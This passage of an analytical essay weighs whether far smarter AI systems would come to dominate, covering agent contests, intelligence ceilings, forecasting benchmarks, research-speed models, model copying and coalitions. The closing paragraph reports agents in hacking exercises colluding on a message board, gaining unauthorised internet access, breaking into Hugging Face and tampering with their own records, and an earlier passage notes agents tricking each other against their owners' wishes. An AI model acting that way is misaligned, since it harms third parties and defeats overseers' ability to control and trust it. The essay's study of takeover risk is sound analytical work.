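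Cheap models do well in some other contests. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. GPT-5.2 came first, only marginally ahead of the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that Gemini 3 Flash also shared the top places with the larger Gemini 3 Pro in rankings that included Werewolf, a multiplayer game with hidden roles. Large differences in general capability thus show up in the results, but smaller ones don't reliably predict who wins.

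### Leaving the table

Outside an experiment, a weaker party can often trade with someone else. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Liang and Xu, an agent could turn down an offer but had no one else to trade with. A strong seller might be able to talk a weak buyer into paying $60 for the bike, but if someone else offers a similar one for $45, the buyer only has to compare two prices. Project Deal had many traders, but most of the goods were personal belongings, so buyers probably had few close substitutes.

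Weaker players could not join forces in these experiments either. Werewolf comes closest to allowing it, since Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) contrasts poker with Werewolf, where players need to build alliances. In a game with alliances, a reputation for strength may even be a disadvantage if it leads the others to remove the strongest player first.

The rules were also fixed. Elsewhere, a customer who bargains badly can go to a shop with set prices, and a stronger party can change the rules. Anthropic warns that in less friendly markets, agents may trick each other into revealing information or taking actions their owners would not want. A strong agent might gain far more that way than by haggling.

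Finally, the contests were short, so a strong agent had little time to learn its rival's habits, and a customer who got a bad deal had no chance to go elsewhere next time. However, more experience does not always help. When Singla and colleagues let models keep notes from one poker tournament to the next, GPT-5.4 seemed to do better and Kimi worse, though with only ten tournaments per comparison, both changes could be due to chance.

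## The argument that smarter AI systems will dominate

The agents in these contests competed for a few dollars or some poker chips. Some people expect AI systems much smarter than humans to win the contests that decide who runs the world. The statistician I. J. Good gave an early version of the argument in 1965, when he predicted that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines and would leave human intelligence far behind. A fuller version has four premises:

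1. AI systems will become far more intelligent than people.
2. Extra intelligence keeps winning the contests that decide power, such as wars, elections and competition between companies.
3. The cost of extra intelligence does not outgrow what it gains.
4. The smartest systems keep their lead, even though rivals can copy them or join forces against them.

If all four premises are true, the smartest AI systems, or the people who control them, could get their way against everyone else's opposition. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are should give all four together a 41% chance. The chance that AI will dominate is then at least 41%, because it could also happen in other ways, such as people handing over control.

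### Room above human intelligence

AI is already well above human level in some fields. No human can compete with the best chess engines on equal terms, and AI systems now solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve. The dispute is about how far intelligence in general can go.

Chollet, who compared increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, explained in March 2026 why he expects a ceiling. He sees intelligence as a conversion ratio, roughly how efficiently a mind turns information into skill, and such a ratio has an upper limit. If the best scientists got 80% of what a perfect reasoner could get from the same information, the perfect reasoner would get only 25% more than they do. The 80% is an illustration, since nobody knows how to measure the true figure.

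Yudkowsky sees no reason why building a mind should become much harder just above the human level. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and they do science with brains that evolved largely for dealing with other people.

Another argument for a ceiling is that humans can already understand anything that any mind can, given enough time and paper, because a patient person can carry out any computer program by hand. But Yudkowsky points out that someone who cannot learn linear algebra would still not understand it after simulating a mathematician on paper. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern imagines an ant that comes to understand human civilisation with the help of billions of years and galaxies of notebooks. No such ant will ever exist, and a human who needs a thousand years to work out an opponent's plan is not much better off than an ant without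 those resources.

The economist Noah Smith thinks Chollet may be right but argues that AI could transform the economy anyway. People cannot quickly produce more human minds, but they can build more data centres and run more copies of an AI system. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert AI researchers and cost about as much to run as today's, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

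Smith also expects AI to find patterns that are too complicated for one person to notice or explain to another. Language may be an example, since AI systems learned to write fluently although linguists never found simple laws that would produce fluent text. Chollet answers that people can get much of the benefit of a machine's speed and memory by using computers as tools. That works less well when a person has to understand each result before taking the next step.

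The first premise therefore matters less than it seems. A million tireless copies of a good strategist could be as hard to beat as one superhuman strategist, at least when the copies can divide the work.

### What human evolution shows

Humans control the planet and chimpanzees do not, which is the best-known evidence that intelligence brings power. Yudkowsky argues that human evolution also shows how the returns to intelligence changed as brains evolved. A mutation might, for example, have let the human brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking had been of little use, natural selection would have shrunk the brain and kept the amount of thinking the same. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that extra brain tissue became more valuable as brains became better organised. In the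 same way, people may spend more on lighting after it becomes cheaper, because they use much more of it.

This is compatible with diminishing returns. Suppose each unit of brain uses 1 unit of resources and the nth unit returns 10/n. The tenth unit returns only as much as it uses, so the brain stops growing at ten units. If better organisation doubles what every unit returns, the nth unit returns 20/n and the brain grows to twenty units, even though each unit still returns less than the one before. Human evolution is therefore good evidence that better algorithms make extra hardware more valuable, but it is weak evidence about what extra hardware would do by itself. Yudkowsky agrees that we can learn almost nothing from it about the size of that return.

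Yudkowsky also argues from the mathematics of natural selection. If a mutation raises the average number of offspring by a small fraction s, its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2s, which is 2% for an advantage of 1% but only 0.02% for an advantage of 0.01%. If each improvement to the brain had helped much less than the last, evolution would therefore have slowed drastically, and the fossil record shows no such slowdown. However, a small advantage in ability can produce a large advantage in offspring. If everyone wanted the cleverest mate, someone only slightly cleverer could have many more children.

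Culture may explain much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Nobody could build a rocket alone, and people can go to the Moon because millions of them share and store what they know. On this view, humans gained most of their power when they crossed a threshold in communication. That can happen only once, so we should not expect a mind smarter than ours to gain as much again.

Yudkowsky replies that humans may have crossed only a small part of the threshold. A physicist needs years to teach a student, while an AI system can copy itself with everything it has learned. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument, because the AI's advantage would then come from copying and communication, and many moderately intelligent systems might have that advantage too.

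Biological limits help explain why human brains stopped growing, but they are less helpful in explaining why humans succeeded. A larger head makes birth more dangerous, and a larger brain needs more food and more years of care. Data centres don't have these limits, so the size at which human brains stopped growing is poor evidence of a ceiling for AI. Humans are also a single example, and a biased one, because only a species that had developed this far would be asking the question.

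In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) disputes that human intelligence has been a success. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. When an asteroid wiped out most species 66 million years ago, small animals with a varied diet did best, and mammals' brains grew mainly after the disaster. Klotz argues that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that creates threats to its own species, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases.

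The comparison with horseshoe crabs is less fair than it looks, because Klotz compares a group of related species with a single species and picks groups famous for having lasted. Klotz concedes that no species before humans was intelligent enough to foresee an asteroid impact, so past mass extinctions could not have tested whether such foresight helps a species survive.

The larger problem is that lasting is different from dominating. Horseshoe crabs have lasted without controlling what happens to any other species, while humans could drive thousands of species to extinction and then die out themselves. If Klotz is right, powerful AI systems are more dangerous, including to themselves, but no less likely to dominate.

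### Long-term plans and political forecasts

The second premise is true only if greater intelligence keeps giving an advantage in contests that depend heavily on luck and other people's reactions. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that it does. They accept that more information processing is very useful for short and medium-term tasks, but expect it to add little to plans that take years. An AI that schemed for power without being a better long-term planner than people would be in much the same position as the many people who already scheme for power.

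Barak and Edelman's evidence is that chief executives seem to be only about one standard deviation above average on intelligence tests. Roughly 10,000 Americans should be at least four standard deviations above average, so large companies could hire much cleverer people if intelligence mattered most. Critics answer that all humans are close together compared with the range of possible minds. If every candidate could see about three moves ahead, a company would choose between them on charm and experience, but this wouldn't show that seeing thirty moves ahead is useless. Barak and Edelman think a sudden change far above the human range is unlikely, though they can't rule it out.

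Long plans can also make small improvements in reliability more valuable. A planner who gets each step right 99% of the time completes a ten-step plan 90% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the planner completes a hundred-step plan just as often. But greater intelligence can bring this improvement only if the failures come from the planner's mistakes. If chance ruins 1% of steps whatever the planner does, even a perfect planner completes a hundred-step plan only 37% of the time.

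Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such irreducible error is common. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that there are few real-world tasks in which AI can far outperform people the way it has in chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

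Their prediction about forecasting is unusually easy to test. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. One common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

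*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported results on ForecastBench that were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the benchmark's organisers later reached a similar conclusion about several systems, saying that the results fit a tie better than a win for AI. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's scores, a leading system called Cassi would have had a 41% chance of scoring at least as well as it did if it were only as accurate as the superforecasters.

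Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disagrees that AI has caught up. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking, but by April only one still was, because more of the questions had been settled. On questions taken from prediction markets, the superforecasters' Brier score was about 0.039 and the best AI's 0.059 (lower is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment also objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so comparing results on old and new questions requires a statistical adjustment. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges this and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

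Tests on past events are also weak because an AI may find the answer while searching for background. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes a system that scored 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters, on questions whose answers were already known. The review concludes that no claim of parity has yet been tested strictly enough to rule out such leaks or luck.

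So far, AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters without clearly passing them, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still stands. We would expect a tie if both had reached the limit of what anyone can predict, but also if AI were passing through the human level on its way up. *The copier line* found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had demonstrably beaten the market prices they were shown. This is consistent with a limit, but market prices already combine many people's knowledge and are hard to beat even when a limit is far away.

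Scott Alexander is about 70% confident that forecasting still has room for improvement. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses research that found prediction markets had only 3% to 6% less error than simple statistical models. Alexander objects that the measure of error used, the square root of the average squared error, makes large differences look small.

A worked example supports him. Suppose a simple model gives the home team a 58% chance in every football match, which is right on average. A better forecaster can tell which half of the matches have a true chance of 70% and which half have 46%. Her error is only 3% smaller by this measure. But if she can bet against someone who uses the simple model, every £1 bet is mispriced by 12p in her favour. Even when most of the error is irreducible, the small part a forecaster can remove may be worth a lot to her.

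Reports of such profits already exist. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes someone who said they had used AI to beat the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes the claim but admits the result could be luck. People who lost money are also less likely to talk about it. The studies of AI trading agents found little sign of such skill. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* expresses doubt that AI forecasting will keep improving at the same pace. It also says that Alexander would give Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit if they turned out to be right about forecasting. An AI that cannot predict elections might still design better weapons or run better companies.

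Politics is especially hard to predict because governments adjust to one another's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain, as Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* notes. This limits a forecaster more than a powerful participant. Gwern stresses that a clever agent can often change the problem instead of solving it. For example, a warehouse owner can paint lines on the floor so that robots don't need to see well. Similarly, a government that cannot predict its rival's next move may be able to make all the likely moves harmless.

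### How small advantages add up

Gwern's main reply to the claim of diminishing returns is that contests can turn a small difference in ability into a large difference in outcome. A horse that is faster by a fraction of a second wins the race. Repetition has a similar effect. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 with a chess engine rated 3358. The engine would score about 94% per game. If it won 94% of games and drew none, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

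Even a slight edge is enough to win overall if there are many rounds. A player with a 55% chance of winning each round has about an 84% chance of winning the majority of 101 rounds, and a 99.9% chance of winning the majority of 1,001. Gwern adds that gains can compound. An investor whose wealth grows 1% a year relative to a rival's is 64% ahead after fifty years.

This reply is strong where a competitor makes many similar decisions, as in trading or managing supplies. It is weaker where one or two events decide the outcome, as in wars between countries, because luck doesn't average out over so few events.

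The rounds also have to stay the same. In real contests, the weaker side can learn from its defeats or refuse to keep playing, as a customer does after a bad deal. If it loses its money or territory in the early rounds, it may never get the chance to do either. Whether a small edge leads to dominance therefore depends on how much each win helps in the next round and how quickly the loser can respond.

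### What each step up costs

The third premise is that extra intelligence remains affordable. This would be false in what Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle", where each further gain takes exponentially more computation and a million copies of a genius achieve only slightly more than one copy would. Humans would then remain cheaper for most skilled work.

Yudkowsky's evidence against this is that our ancestors' brains grew only a few times larger over the millions of years in which they went from simple stone tools to science. If greater ability always needed exponentially more hardware, their brains would have had to grow much more. Most of the improvement probably came from better organisation, which is easy to copy once someone has found it.

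Naam gave an example of how the difficulty of designing minds could stop AIs from building smarter AIs. If that difficulty rises with the square of a mind's intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern objects that the AI could get a second mind of equal intelligence by copying itself. The example also assumes a fixed amount of computation, although a successful AI or its owner could buy more.

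Computer scientists have proved that some problems become enormously harder as they grow, but this matters less in practice than it might seem. Finding the shortest route through thousands of cities can take a huge amount of computation. A nearly perfect route is much easier to find, and programmers have found one through 1.9 million cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. A delivery company would gain almost nothing by shortening its route by another 0.05%.

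Diminishing returns also don't prevent dominance if the total gain is large enough. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. Gwern thinks each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans still took over the planet. Neuron count is a poor measure of intelligence, though, since elephants have three times as many neurons as humans.

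How fast AI research can accelerate depends on the returns to research effort. These returns are probably near or above the threshold of 1, but they are very uncertain. Even if they are high enough, research that can't be done on a computer has to wait for experiments.

### Luuk's limit on better guesses

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) calculates how much faster a more intelligent researcher can make discoveries when each idea needs a test. The researcher chooses from a pool of hypotheses, of which a share φ is productive. The researcher picks the best hypothesis with probability b and otherwise picks at random, so a test succeeds with probability b + (1 − b)φ.

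If two researchers have skills b₁ and b₂, the first makes discoveries faster by a factor of

M = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)φ] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)φ].

The table uses a skill of 0.9 for a superintelligent AI and 0.1 for an ordinary researcher. The last two columns show how often the AI would win Tullock's contest if M were its advantage in effort.

| Share of productive ideas (φ) | Speed advantage (M) | AI wins if d = 1 | AI wins if d = 3 |
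|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 89% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 83% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 63% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 52% | 56% |

When half the ideas are good, choosing well makes little difference, because a random choice often works. When good ideas are rare, M approaches b₁/b₂, which is 9 here, but never exceeds it. Luuk concludes that people who expect AI to take over within days or weeks face a dilemma, because intelligence gives a large advantage only in fields where most ideas fail, and in the physical sciences each failure takes time to discover.

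In Luuk's simulations, when each test took one unit of time, the superintelligent agent needed 10.5 units to make all the available discoveries and the ordinary one needed 90. When each test took a hundred units, they needed 979 and 8,753. The AI was almost nine times as fast in both cases, but slow tests made it wait much longer. Waiting for approval hurt the AI more than its rival. When ten important tests in the fast setting needed approval that took twenty times as long as an ordinary test, the AI went from 8.6 times as fast as its rival to 2.8 times, because it had wasted little time before and now spent most of its time waiting.

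The limit rests on two questionable assumptions. The first is that a test takes the same time whoever runs it. But a good scientist often finds a quicker test, or one that settles many questions at once. If the AI's tests took a fifth as long, its advantage at φ = 0.1 would be 24 instead of 4.8. Luuk replies that a new method also needs testing before anyone can rely on it, but accepts that it could then make later experiments much faster and that the model leaves this out.

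The second assumption is that skill cannot exceed 1, since it is a probability. The size of the limit then depends almost entirely on how good humans are, which nobody has measured. If φ is 0.1 and the AI's skill is 0.9, its advantage is 8.3 when human skill is 0.01 but only 1.7 when human skill is 0.5. All the agents in the simulations ended up with roughly the same discoveries, so the model rules out by assumption the possibility that a superior mind might find something an ordinary one never would.

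The need for experiments can slow research. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. Yudkowsky accepts that telescopes and particle accelerators limit some sciences, but notes that most laboratories close at night. If instruments were the main constraint, their owners would run them around the clock. So in most fields, researchers' time probably limits progress more than equipment does, and AI could speed up research considerably before experiments became the limit.

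Tests are faster in computer-based work, and Luuk treats such work as an exception to the argument against a rapid takeover. But it still has some slow steps. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading AI model can take three months or more. Bottlenecks may also slow one side more than the other. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each person.

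Limiting an AI system's speed does not limit its power. In the table, a rival that is 4.8 times as fast nearly always wins a decisive contest. Slow experiments give everyone else more time to react, but this helps only if they can use it to catch up or work together.

### Copying the leader

The fourth premise may be the hardest to defend, because AI systems are easier to copy than human skills. Developers can distil a stronger model by training their own on its answers. American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of doing this to American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

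It is unclear how much distillation has helped the Chinese developers, who have a reason to play it down. Their American rivals have an interest in blaming it for Chinese progress.

Distillation is limited because a rival can learn only from the outputs it can see. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use their new systems internally before releasing them. A laboratory that kept its best model to itself and used it for research could stay ahead, though it would give up the income from selling it. A company that only distils also depends on others to make new discoveries, like the copiers in Rogers' model.

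AI may make other kinds of knowledge easier to copy. Smith cites Zeiss, the German company that makes extremely precise mirrors for chip-making machines. Its skill consists of many small techniques spread among its employees, so no one person could reveal it all. Smith suggests that AI could use recordings and sensor data to help lagging firms develop such techniques much faster. That would shrink the leaders' advantage in many industries, including some that AI developers depend on.

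Computing capacity is harder to copy, and a short delay matters more when capacity grows fast. If the number of AI agents that the leading developer can run grows fourfold every year, a developer whose capacity is six months behind can run only half as many. If the number only doubled each year, the same delay would leave that developer with 71% as many.

### Joining forces against the leader

Weaker rivals can also form a coalition. Suppose a leader has a strength of 4 in Tullock's contest and three rivals have a strength of 1 each. If d = 1, the rivals together win 43% of the time whether or not they cooperate. If the contest is more decisive, with d = 3, they win only 4% of the time separately but 30% if they can fully combine their strength. Cooperation helps more in the second case, where the leader would otherwise almost always win.

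Combining strength is difficult in practice. Garry Kasparov won a chess match against "the World", in which the public chose the World's moves. Yudkowsky argues that humanity is less formidable than one would expect from its numbers, because few people work on any one problem, they duplicate each other's work, and they need years of training and regular sleep. One well-funded AI project might therefore match the effective human effort on a particular problem. This argument is more convincing for a scientific problem than for a war, in which a coalition can also use its factories, soldiers and control of electricity.

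Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks on power work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A state with a modest lead in military research might use a sudden acceleration in AI to make that lead decisive. Its rivals might foresee this and attack first, which could stop the leader but do terrible harm. The balance of power could survive if the technology spreads quickly or if AI helps defenders more than attackers.

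Copying and coalitions protect AI companies and states from each other better than they protect people from AI. When both sides in a negotiation upgrade to a stronger model, neither gains much over the other, but a person without such a model is still at a disadvantage. Many equally capable AI systems could outcompete humans even if none of them dominates the others.

The systems might also cooperate with each other. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its agents hacking exercises to complete separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident shows that people cannot count on AI systems to stay divided, though it does not show that the agents wanted power, since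 they may only have wanted to pass the exercises.
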